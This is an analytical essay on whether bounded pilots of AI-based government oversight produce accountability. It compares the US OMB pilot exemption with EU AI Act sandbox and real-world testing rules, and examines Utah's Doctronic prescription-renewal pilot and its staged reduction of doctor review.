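# Pilot deployments of automated oversight and whether they produce accountability

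## What a pilot of automated oversight is and what accountability requires

Automated oversight is the use of an AI or statistical system to check, select, approve or refuse the conduct or claims of people, firms or officials. Examples include software that ranks tax returns for audit and software that screens treatment requests for an insurer. Governments can also use it to oversee their own agencies. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation (2026) reported in May that it had collected information on 259 entities in the country's regulatory landscape. To inform its future work, it was using AI to help analyse them against 24 metrics, covering areas such as staff numbers, institutional form and regulatory powers. If the software miscounted an agency's staff, the agency would probably lose nothing until an official acted on the figure, and it could correct the mistake by citing its own annual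 report.

Software that refuses a medical claim or stops a benefit leaves far less room for correction. Governments that want to use AI for such purposes often begin with a bounded pilot. This is a live trial, meaning that its results affect real people, and its organisers limit it in advance by scale, time, place, type of case or permitted action. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people, is running one on requests for treatment, and Utah is running others on prescriptions. Organisers usually promise that safeguards and evidence will govern any wider use. How far that promise binds them depends on whether anyone outside the project can obtain the facts, judge them and impose a consequence.

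Officials often defend a pilot by saying its stakes are low. Here, stakes are low when an error in a single case is small, quickly noticed and reversible for the person affected. A patient notices a wrongly delayed operation at once, but the harm may be permanent. An agency can easily repay a benefit it set too low, but the claimant may not notice the error without knowing the right amount. A pilot with few cases can still have high stakes, because a trial on fifty patients can harm each of them as badly as a national scheme would.

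### Deciding, selecting and checking

Some automated systems approve or refuse a claim without an official looking at the case before the decision takes effect. Others only advise an official, and courts have given weight to the difference. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) cites *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which a state supreme court let a criminal judge use an algorithm's risk score at sentencing because the score was not the "determinative factor". The distinction is clear on paper, but in practice it depends on how often the official departs from the advice.

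Many systems used in inspection and audit select cases for people to examine. Coglianese and Lai report an estimate that machine learning could raise the number of water-pollution violators that US regulators identify by as much as 600 percent, by better choosing which plants to visit. A human inspector still makes the finding, and the firm can contest it, but the selection itself has effects that nobody contests. A firm may face repeated visits without learning why, and the neighbours of a polluting plant that the system passed over will not be told.

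A system may also check the work of officials, for instance by looking for irregular contracts or inconsistent rulings. The New Zealand analysis of regulatory bodies resembles this in a milder form. Officials usually have some power over such a check, since they may hold the data, control the budget or have the authority to switch the system off. They may therefore be able to suppress correct findings, whereas the worry with benefit claimants is that they cannot challenge errors.

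### Accountability as a relation

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, court or audit office.

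Each part of the definition rules something out. A brochure for the general public is not an account, because no particular forum receives it. An agency that reports only when it chooses to is not accountable, because it has no obligation to report. Consultation before a decision, however wide, does not count either, because an account covers what the actor has already done. Bovens requires only that a consequence be possible, such as a fine, a forced resignation or bad publicity, and it need not come from the forum itself. Ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste but usually cannot enforce a remedy. They rely on parliament to press the minister, who then presses the agency, and the process can stall at any of these steps.

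Bovens traces the word "accountability" back to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, whereas today people expect the authorities to answer to citizens. Automated oversight is closer to William's count, because it helps a state count and check its subjects. An agency can become much better at this without owing anyone a fuller account of its own conduct. In a later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, the good behaviour of public officials, from accountability as a mechanism through which somebody can call them to account. A project team may behave conscientiously even if no one can call it to account.

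For a pilot, the definition yields five questions: who answers, to whom, with what information, by what standard, and with what consequence?

When an agency buys a system from a company, it is hard to settle who is accountable. The Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), guidance for New Zealand's regulators, places accountability with the legally authorised decision-makers, not with the tool or the vendor. The legal position is clear, but the ministry also notes that vendors rarely grant access to a model's internal workings, so an official may have to answer for a refusal she cannot explain. Where a system's outputs inform decisions about rights or entitlements, the ministry therefore wants vendors to explain, in terms decision-makers can understand, why the system produces them. It also recommends contracts with performance measures, audit rights and exit plans.

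The choice of forum matters just as much. The ministry suggests that a regulator set up an internal AI governance group to oversee risk assessments and review performance. Bovens counts a superior as a forum, so this is a kind of accountability, but the group may want the project to succeed as much as the people running it do. The ministry also asks regulators to let people request a review, including an appeal to a human, where AI has influenced an outcome. An appeal gives the affected person a forum, but it usually corrects only one case, so many appeals can succeed without anyone having to defend the pilot as a whole.

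Any forum needs to know how many cases the system handled, how often it erred, and how often reviewers overruled it, and the project may be the only source of this information. In *Structuring a "Dense Complexity"*, a study of American administrative law, Jerry Mashaw (2005) observed that political overseers check on agencies only occasionally and often lack the information to monitor them well. If a project never collects the error rate, a legislator cannot obtain it later.

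Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, asked who should hold whom to account "and according to what standards". On standards, Coglianese and Lai argue that automation could make administration more accountable than human discretion under a vague statute, because a machine-learning system works only if its designers state its goal with mathematical precision. The argument has some force, since a written objective gives critics something definite to attack, but a precise goal can still be the wrong one. A system that predicts which firms past inspectors would have cited may do so perfectly while missing the same violations they missed. Someone must still justify the choice of goal, and Coglianese and Lai themselves rely on operators who act responsibly and answer to the public. The forum also needs a standard for the pilot as a whole, such as a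 tolerable rate of wrongful refusals. Unless the organisers set that standard beforehand, they can adjust it to fit the results.

A pilot allows for several consequences that a permanent programme does not. The forum may be able to suspend the pilot, block its extension, have the agency end the contract or order redress for the people it harmed. If the pilot will be expanded whatever the forum concludes, giving an account to the forum changes little.

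### Control and transparency without accountability

Control is the power to change or stop the system. Someone can have that power without being obliged to explain how they use it, as an English trial of individual budgets shows. Starting in 2006, researchers randomly assigned social care users in thirteen local authorities to either a budget for buying their own services or the usual care. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015) describe in *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* how, less than a year into the programme, a new minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that individual budgets would become national policy, although the evaluation had not finished. Local staff then had to explain to people in the comparison group why they were still withholding a budget. Parliament could have questioned Lewis, as it can any minister, but the pilot's design did not oblige him to justify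 going ahead without the findings.

A body can also hold someone to account without being able to direct their work. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who had to answer allegations of nepotism and corruption before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice, and whose career was ruined by the publicity. Neither court could direct her work while she held office. Accountability after the fact may deter later misconduct, but it comes too late for the first people harmed. A pilot therefore needs someone with the power to stop it as well as someone to judge it.

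Transparency gives a forum information but guarantees nothing more. England's Department of Health ran a large randomised trial of telehealth, the remote monitoring of patients' symptoms. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015) report in *Policy experiments* that the department published headline reductions in deaths and hospital use without the researchers' caveats, and added savings estimates that were not among the research findings. The prime minister, David Cameron, called the trial "a huge success". The researchers' papers in the *British Medical Journal* did report fewer deaths and hospital admissions, but a later one concluded that telehealth was not a cost-effective addition to standard care. Anyone could then compare the government's version with the published results, but publication alone did not oblige the government to explain the difference.

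### The case for starting small

The Ministry for Regulation's *Grow as you learn*, a short companion to its main guidance, advises regulators to start small, in lower-risk areas where staff can easily check the outputs and errors are unlikely to cause harm. It calls this method "iterative unleashing". Staff first learn how the tools produce their outputs and where they are unreliable, and leaders set out which uses are acceptable. A team then picks a narrow problem, such as finding themes in complaints, after considering whether a simpler fix would do. If the trial works, the next one builds on it, and regulators share what they learned. Throughout, authorised people continue to make decisions about suitability, approvals and enforcement.

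The ministry also wants regulators to be able to pause or stop every pilot without disrupting their core functions. This may be the most valuable item in the guide. Once an agency has let go of the staff who did the work by hand, switching off the software creates a backlog, so the agency has little power to stop the pilot in practice. In the ministry's view, a pilot that exposes poor data or unprepared staff has served its purpose.

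On the five questions, the New Zealand approach is strong on who answers and on keeping control, but it offers much less on outside forums and consequences. The Ministry for Regulation (2026) described the guidance as "high level and advisory" in a July reply to an information request. The law firm Buddle Findlay notes that New Zealand has no statutory equivalent of Australia's duty to disclose automated decision-making, which takes effect in December 2026. Other law, including the Privacy Act, still binds regulators, but a regulator that skips the small, reversible beginning is only disregarding advice.

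The idea that governments should test a policy before committing to it long predates AI. British pilots multiplied after 1997, and the Cabinet Office commissioned a review of them. In that review, *Trying It Out*, Jowell (2003) drew on a survey of nine departments and interviews with officials and ministers. He wanted to reserve the word "pilot" for rigorous early evaluations of a policy that can still be adjusted. He also distinguished impact pilots, which measure a policy's effects against a comparison group, from process pilots, which explore how best to deliver it. The distinction also applies to automated oversight, where a trial may show that the software runs and that inspectors open it every morning without showing whether inspections have improved.

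Jowell argued that pilots take time and money, but less than a flaw built into a national programme would waste, so he counted a pilot that reveals a bad policy as a success. He held that a pilot must run its full course before roll-out, and that the ministers and officials closest to the policy should consider keeping their distance from decisions about the pilot's methods and the release of its findings. He also held that departments should have a mechanism in place to adapt or abandon the policy, and should make the pilot's results and methods freely available.

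He acknowledged that practice often fell short. Some policies were so settled that the pilot was redundant from the start. Others were piloted so that a controversial decision could be quietly shelved. One minister reported being offered a list of labels for a pilot, all equally unsuitable.

### Trials and audits as reassurance

Some critics see these as more than lapses. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, examined the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, when checks spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's own systems of control instead of the work itself. They can find every procedure in order, and so reassure the public, without establishing whether the work is good. The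 same could happen in a pilot if an auditor confirms that a human signed each decision but does not check whether she read the file.

One critic of Power's thesis, Josephine Maltby, replied to his 1994 essay on the subject in *There is no such thing as audit society*. She began by granting that his terms had spread through the social sciences and into serious journalism. That popularity is weak evidence that audits fail. Mashaw addressed a similar charge in administrative law, where critics describe legal controls on officials as "symbolic comfort to the uninformed". He thought that these critics often overstate their case, but accepted that legal control of government is incomplete. Power's argument is most useful as a suspicion to test in each pilot, by asking what the check would have revealed if the system had been working badly.

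Ettelt and her colleagues provide more direct evidence about pilots, from 31 interviews with officials, evaluators and local managers. They found that pilots in three English health and care programmes served four purposes: to test a policy, to start implementing it, to show others how to implement it, and to learn how to make it work. These purposes overlapped, changed over time and sometimes conflicted. A randomised trial makes sense only if its sponsors are unsure whether the policy works, yet during the telehealth trial the health department was paying for a network that encouraged local health organisations to consider investing in telehealth. Officials had wanted a randomised trial partly because doctors and the Treasury would find it persuasive, so a rigorous method is poor evidence that the sponsor has an open mind. One researcher recalled hearing the reply "I just refuse to believe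 it" when researchers first presented their findings on individual budgets, which were less favourable than officials had expected.

Three programmes from one department cannot show how common this is. The researchers negotiated the selection with officials, which tilted the sample towards well-evaluated pilots, so political pressure evidently reaches even careful trials. The telehealth case also counts against the idea that trials are merely ritual, because it produced a published finding that contradicted the prime minister. A forum could have used that finding, but the link between evidence and consequences was weak.

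Strengthening that step has a drawback. Mashaw warned that when judges or political controllers call officials to account, they can stifle experiment and demoralise people who were trying to act responsibly. The New Zealand ministry wants staff to know that a failed trial will not reflect badly on them. Fear of punishment gives people a reason to hide errors, and a pilot whose errors are hidden is useless to any forum. Consequences could instead fall on the project, through suspension or a refused extension, while employees who report its faults are protected. But a vendor whose next contract depends on a good result, or a minister who has already announced one, would still have a reason to hide errors.

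## How pilots are limited and which safeguards the limits remove

A limit on a pilot caps the harm it can do, even when the people running it hide their errors. If software may handle only 500 claims, it cannot wrongly refuse more than 500. But governments treat limits as a reason to relax the rules that would apply to full use. A claimant in a small trial can then have less legal protection than she would have under the full programme.

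### What each limit protects against

A cap on the number of cases limits the total harm, and it may keep the workload small enough for staff to check every result. How well the cap works depends on what counts as a case. A pilot in audit selection may allow only fifty inspections but use software that scores every firm in the region to choose them, so the firms ranked low are also part of the experiment.

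A time limit stops a pilot from becoming permanent just because nobody ends it. It also forces a review of a system whose accuracy may have fallen as the cases changed. Agencies can avoid the limit by extending the pilot or by starting a second one with a new version of the software. Restricting a pilot to one place helps contain the harm and leaves other places for comparison, but the harm can still spread through shared records. If software in one county flags a claimant for possible fraud and the flag stays in a shared database, an official in another county may act on it years later.

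An agency can also exclude the types of case in which errors would do the most damage, such as claims from families with young children. Someone then has to sort the cases correctly before the software processes them, and a busy office may rely on a form that the claimant filled in wrongly. This limit is especially prone to scope creep, in which a system comes to be used for more than anyone tested and approved, because each new type of case resembles the last and doesn't look like a new project.

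Some pilots restrict what the software may do, for example by letting it approve claims but not refuse them. A wrong approval costs the state money, whereas a wrong refusal can leave a family unable to pay rent, so the rule shifts the risk to the state, which can better bear it. However, officials who know that the software did not approve a claim may treat that as a reason to refuse it, so the software can still influence refusals.

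Consent lets people avoid the risk altogether. It offers little protection if the alternative is a three-month queue for a human decision, or if claimants fear that opting out will look suspicious. It also works badly for some kinds of oversight, since a firm that falsifies its safety records would opt out of software designed to catch it. Reversibility helps people already in the pilot, but it can't undo every harm. A tenant who has lost her flat does not get it back when the benefits office repays six months of rent support.

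Limiting a pilot's size, duration and location does little to reduce the harm to any one person. Limits on the type of case and on what the software may do can reduce it, as can consent and reversibility, but the US exemption for pilots sets no strict requirements for any of these.

### The US exemption for pilots

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for US federal agencies in its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum's main safeguards apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. OMB presumes that a use is high-impact if an agency relies on AI to decide who keeps a benefit, to detect benefit fraud or to allocate care under public insurance. An official can depart from that presumption by explaining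 why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

An agency using high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices. Before deployment, it must test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the vendor will not share its code or data, the agency can run test cases through the system and study the outputs. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the existing process, examines the data and considers possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for harm, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must also offer people affected by the system's decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal, and let users and the public send feedback.

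Several of these practices are qualified. For instance, agencies must offer people an appeal only "when appropriate", so they keep some discretion even when they comply fully. The practices are still binding, because an agency that does not comply must stop using the AI.

A pilot of a proposed use is exempt from all seven practices if it meets four conditions. One is that the pilot must be limited in scale and duration, but OMB gives no figure for either. A six-month trial on 2,000 people would clearly meet this condition. An agency that serves tens of millions could argue that a two-year trial on 200,000 people does too. The exemption also does not address extensions or consecutive pilots.

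The agency's chief AI officer must certify that the pilot may go forward, and the agency must track the certification centrally. This at least puts one senior official on record as approving the pilot. However, OMB sets no test for the officer to apply and does not specify who may read the record. The officer must also promote AI adoption across the agency, and so has a professional reason to want more pilots.

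People who may interact with the AI must, "when possible", be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. This wording fits a chatbot better than automated oversight. A claimant does not interact, in any ordinary sense, with a program that scores her file in the background, so an agency might conclude that the condition does not cover her.

The last condition requires the agency to apply the minimum practices "where practicable". A strict reading would remove much of the exemption, because most agencies could test software on old cases or let people appeal. But the agency decides what is practicable, and the exemption does not require it to record its reasons. If it decides that none of the practices is practicable, a pilot can go ahead without prior testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, human review or an appeal.

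The exemption does not override other law, so claimants keep any statutory right to a hearing before a benefit stops. The memorandum adds little to that right, since OMB says it governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public.

Outside a pilot, an agency that wants to skip a practice needs a waiver from its chief AI officer. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that OMB kept the waiver process from its earlier memorandum but now explicitly requires public disclosure. A waiver brings much heavier duties than a pilot does:

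| | Waiver of a minimum practice | Pilot exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief AI officer, who may not delegate the decision | Chief AI officer, with no rule against delegation |
| Grounds | Written finding, from a risk assessment of the particular system, that compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The four conditions, with no written risk assessment |
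| Renewal | Officer certifies every year that the waiver is still valid | No rule on renewal |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days of granting or revoking it | None specific to pilots |
| Publication | Summary of the waiver and its justification | None specific to pilots |

An agency must therefore explain to the public why it is waiving a single practice, but it can omit all seven in a pilot without publishing a reason. This gives project teams an incentive to call their work a pilot. The annual inventories of AI uses that most agencies must publish are a partial check. In one of them, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* (2026) found a high-impact State Department use in its pilot phase, which the department later retired. Such an entry can alert outsiders to a pilot, but M-25-21 does not require it to include the grounds for the certification.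 FedScoop also reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs had retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, which exempted them from the minimum practices. Ending live use is a proper response to missing safeguards, but an agency could also gain the exemption by relabelling a live system as a pilot.

Later federal documents have left the exemption in place. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers contracts for large language models and expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, existing documents remain unchanged until further action modifies them.

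An agency may also avoid the minimum practices by showing that its use of AI is not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported in August that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, thought several uses in recruitment were likely not high-impact. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM reasons that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if the official independently reviews the applicant's record and decides on that basis, but that the use is high-impact if she merely approves the output. The distinction is sensible, but an agency can apply it honestly only if it knows how its officials use the output, and it may have no evidence of that before a pilot.

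### European sandboxes and real-world tests

The main requirements of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits. Developers may test such a system on real people, inside or outside a regulatory sandbox, before it reaches the market.

In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority supervises selected organisations while they develop and test a product. Article 57 of the EU AI Act, reproduced as amended in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires the developer and the authority to agree a plan with safeguards and a limited duration. The authority can suspend the test, temporarily or permanently, if nothing effectively reduces a significant risk. The developer remains liable for damage to third parties, but it faces no fine for breaching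 the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Injured people must then bring their own claims, whereas a regulator could have imposed a fine without them.

Article 59 of the EU's AI Act lets developers in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but the processing may not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data is used. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) describes this restriction as particularly challenging. The restriction pushes such projects towards shadow mode, in which the system runs on real cases but its output does not affect any decision.

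For tests outside a sandbox, Article 60 requires the developer to submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The authority must approve the plan, although in countries that allow tacit approval, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within thirty days. The test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to six more after explaining why to the authority. It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

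People must also give informed consent before the test. Article 61, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, lists what they must be told first, including the aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause them. They can withdraw later without penalty. The Act exempts law enforcement tests from the consent requirement where asking for consent would defeat the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the developer must delete their data afterwards.

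These conditions are firmer than the American ones. Article 60 sets a numerical limit on duration, though not on the number of people, and an authority outside the project must approve the plan. At least in a sandbox, that authority is not entirely neutral, because the Act directs it to use its discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation".

Publicity is weaker. When a sandbox project ends, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results, but the public may see it only if both the authority and the developer agree. Even the Commission needs the developer's agreement to read it. The public also can't see the register entry for a test outside a sandbox unless the developer consents. National authorities must publish their annual sandbox reports or abstracts of them, and the full reports must cover incidents and lessons learnt. An outsider could learn that something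 went wrong without learning which system was responsible. Developers with poor results can also keep their exit reports private, which makes it harder to study whether sandboxes make products safer.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. The duties had been due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefit decisions and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation also extended Article 60 to AI in many of those products. A new Article 60a lets member states permit tests of AI in certain other products, including machinery, under national frameworks. Member states must notify the Commission of these frameworks.

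Each member state has until 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline, to have at least one sandbox in operation, alone or with other countries. The European Commission's AI Office must keep a public list of planned and existing sandboxes, so anyone counting them has to separate those that accept projects from those that are only planned. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements to implementing rules, which the Commission has published in draft.

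According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, the framework for real-world testing took effect on 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the postponed high-risk duties apply to benefit systems. Until then, a developer that tests such a system under Article 60 needs consent and an approved plan, while one that puts it straight into service needs neither and is not yet subject to those duties. Data protection law applies to both.

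### One benefits pilot under both sets of rules

Suppose a national housing agency pilots software that checks whether tenants still qualify for rent support. The pilot lasts six months and covers 2,000 renewals in one city. The software recommends whether to continue each tenant's support, and an official confirms or changes the recommendation. In one case, the software mistakes a single payment of back wages for a monthly salary and recommends stopping support. The official confirms this without opening the file, the support stops, and the landlord begins eviction proceedings.

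If the agency is a US federal agency, OMB presumes that the use is high-impact because it determines whether tenants stay eligible for a benefit. The agency might try to rebut the presumption by pointing to the official's review, but by OPM's reasoning the use would still be high-impact if the official confirmed without reading the file. The pilot exemption is easier to use. The chief AI officer certifies the trial, and the agency decides that it cannot let tenants opt out, because those who conceal income would be the first to do so. It also decides that an impact assessment is impracticable in the time available.

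The tenant may receive an ordinary letter that does not mention the software, and she may not know to ask about it unless she or her lawyer finds the pilot in the agency's inventory. She can use whatever appeal housing law already gives her, and might win back her support, but she cannot rely on M-25-21 to object that nobody tested the software. The exemption sets no threshold at which the safeguards return, even if the agency extends the trial to three more cities.

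If the agency is in an EU country and the software is not yet on the market, the developer could run the pilot under Article 60. The authority would have to approve the plan, and the tenant would have to agree before the software assessed her. She would know whom to contact and could ask the agency to reverse the result. Reversal would restore her rent support but might come too late to stop the eviction. The authority could require the agency to keep paying until the time for an appeal had passed. Because the pilot needs tenants' consent, those who conceal income would probably refuse to take part, and the agency would learn little about how well the software detects them.

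The European tenant is worse off if the agency buys a product that is already on the market. Article 60 covers only testing before a product is sold or put into service. Using a finished product on 2,000 people is ordinary use, whatever the project's size or name. After 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties would generally apply in full, subject to a grace period for systems already on the market. If the pilot began in January 2027, neither those duties nor the Article 60 conditions would protect her. She could still rely on data protection law and any appeal under national housing law.

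### Whether a trial should have fewer protections

During the trial, the American tenant had fewer safeguards than OMB promises people affected after it ends. Errors are most likely during a trial because nobody has yet seen the system handle live cases. Later claimants may benefit from the correction of errors that harmed the first ones. Article 60 partly addresses this by requiring that people in a test give consent and that the system's decisions be reversible, in return for the loss of some protections of full compliance. The American exemption guarantees people in a trial much less in return.

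A serious argument for lighter rules is that requiring full compliance before any trial would prevent learning. An agency cannot know how much time the software will save until its staff have used it, so part of the impact assessment must be guesswork. A small team might spend a year on documents for a product that turns out to be useless. The European Union's delay of the high-risk duties supports the argument, because it happened partly because the technical standards that developers need to comply were late. If every trial had required full compliance first, developers would have struggled to run any while they waited.

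This argument is persuasive for only some of OMB's practices. It justifies a provisional impact assessment, which the agency completes as results come in, but not skipping tests on past cases. The housing agency could test the software on old renewals whose outcomes it knows, and could also run it in shadow mode for a few months. Shadow mode cannot show how officials respond to the software's advice, so the agency would still learn from a live trial, but it would begin the trial knowing about errors such as the one over back wages.

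The need to learn also does not explain why a pilot should lack an appeal. An agency can hear appeals without prior knowledge of the software, and staff should be able to handle the number that arise from 2,000 cases. Appeals also produce evidence, because each successful one identifies a mistake. Omitting monitoring would defeat the purpose of the exemption, since an agency that does not record what the system did cannot learn much from the trial.

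Consent is harder because protecting people conflicts with learning from the pilot. The European exception for law enforcement suggests a compromise in which an agency may test without consent if the test cannot harm the people in it. In a rent support pilot, the software could flag a tenant for investigation, but payments would continue until an official had independently examined the evidence. Some ineligible tenants would receive money for longer, and the agency would have to count that as a cost of the trial.

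OMB could also keep the exemption but remove the incentive to misuse it by requiring a published summary of each pilot, as it already does for each waiver. Outsiders would then know which practices an agency had left out and could challenge its claim that following them was impracticable.

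## Reducing human review in stages: the Utah prescription pilots

Utah has published its contracts with two companies whose software renews prescriptions, so outsiders can read which rules the state relaxed and what it asked for in return. The software approves or refuses a patient's request for medicine, a decision the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. Doctors check its decisions closely at first and less as the pilot goes on.

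A plan like this depends on stage gates, which are conditions a pilot must meet before it moves to a stage with more cases or less human review. The simplest is a count, such as 250 patients. A count ensures some checking, but the pilot passes even if doctors disagreed with the software half the time. The organisers can instead require a result, such as agreement in 98 percent of cases, which anyone with the figures can verify. Or they can require a regulator's written permission. A regulator can consider unforeseen problems, but may also give in to a company impatient to expand.

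A stop rule is a commitment, made in advance, to end or suspend a pilot if a particular result or event occurs, such as one serious injury. The people in charge can usually stop a pilot without such a rule, but having one makes it harder for them to persuade themselves after an injury that the case was exceptional.

### What Doctronic's software may renew

Doctronic runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the company's terms for renewing prescriptions. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. Utah's legislature created the office in 2024 and allowed it to offer companies temporary relief from state rules. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently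 Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the state's Division of Professional Licensing, which agreed not to pursue the company for unlicensed practice while it keeps to the agreement.

The software may renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The list includes vitamin C and melatonin, but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding. Doctronic's proposal described routine renewals as lower-risk and so suited to lighter regulation. That reasoning fits vitamin C better than blood thinners. A patient on a blood thinner who has developed a stomach ulcer may not learn that the renewal was a mistake until she bleeds, and the harm may be permanent.

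The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) describes the list as excluding injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposes requiring laboratory results for apixaban, rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, which were all on the list.

Suppose a patient has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that the software may renew. She opens an account, reads that she is dealing with AI and consents to take part. An outside firm verifies her identity. She photographs her pill bottle, and the software checks that the name on the label matches hers and reads the drug and dose. It then searches Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, for a more recent prescription. If her doctor has since changed the dose, the request goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

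Otherwise the software asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or recent laboratory tests. It also checks her allergies and other medicines. It approves the renewal if her answers fit clinical guidelines and passes her to a doctor if they raise a concern. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system approved the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

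Much of this depends on what the patient remembers and chooses to disclose, because Surescripts records which drugs she collected but not her blood pressure or kidney function. The office acknowledged in its memorandum that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or accept a free video appointment, and that it record the reasons of those who decline. A strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office also noted that Utah already allows pharmacists to dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, but conceded that the comparison is imperfect because a local pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember her.

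### From every renewal to a sample

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends its approvals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Published accounts of these numbers conflict. In January, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, gave a similar account. The agreement sets a single total of 250 patients. The drug list has at least nine classes, so a threshold for each would have required doctors to check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. A single total allows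 fewer than two patients per drug on average. A few common drugs probably account for most requests, so the first request for rivaroxaban could arrive after doctors have stopped checking in advance.

Under the agreement, sampling begins only after doctors have reviewed every decision for the 1,000 patients in the second phase. But Dinsmore also described random sampling of about 10 percent as coming directly after the first phase, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gave 10 percent as the sample for the second.

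Moving from one phase to the next essentially depends on reaching a count. The agreement names several measures for the first phase, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no threshold for them. It also does not expressly require the state's permission to move on. State officials wrote in April that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before the second phase, but they did not define consistent safety. The first-phase measures also include the share of requests the software approves, which Doctronic could raise by making the software less cautious.

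The agreement sets no conditions that would automatically stop the pilot. Either the office or the company may end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic would then lose its protection and face the ordinary penalties if it carried on. The office can also prescribe further safeguards, so it could restore full review without ending the pilot. Nothing obliges the office to use these broad powers. If Doctronic learns that a renewal has harmed a patient, it must report the harm, but the pilot continues unless the office decides otherwise.

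### The first five months

Doctronic must send the office a monthly report on how many requests the software approved and refused and how often doctors agreed, with redacted examples and any complaints. In May the state published results for the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarised. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before accepting the other 9 percent. The software escalated the remaining 28 percent to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31 percent of these escalations overly cautious. So for every 100 requests, the software recommended six or seven renewals that the reviewing doctor was not ready to accept, and made about nine escalations that doctors thought unnecessary.

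The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor looked at the cases in which the first wanted more information, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. That figure is biased in the software's favor because only the cases the first doctor questioned received a second review. A second review of the approvals might have found errors that the first doctor missed, especially if automation bias had led that doctor to accept the software's recommendation too readily.

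Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in its first phase, which covers 250 patients, but some patients renewed several drugs, so the patient limit does not give the number of renewals. Without a count, outsiders cannot tell whether the doctors held back three renewals or twenty. They also cannot tell whether the pilot stayed in its first phase because the state was cautious or because few patients had signed up.

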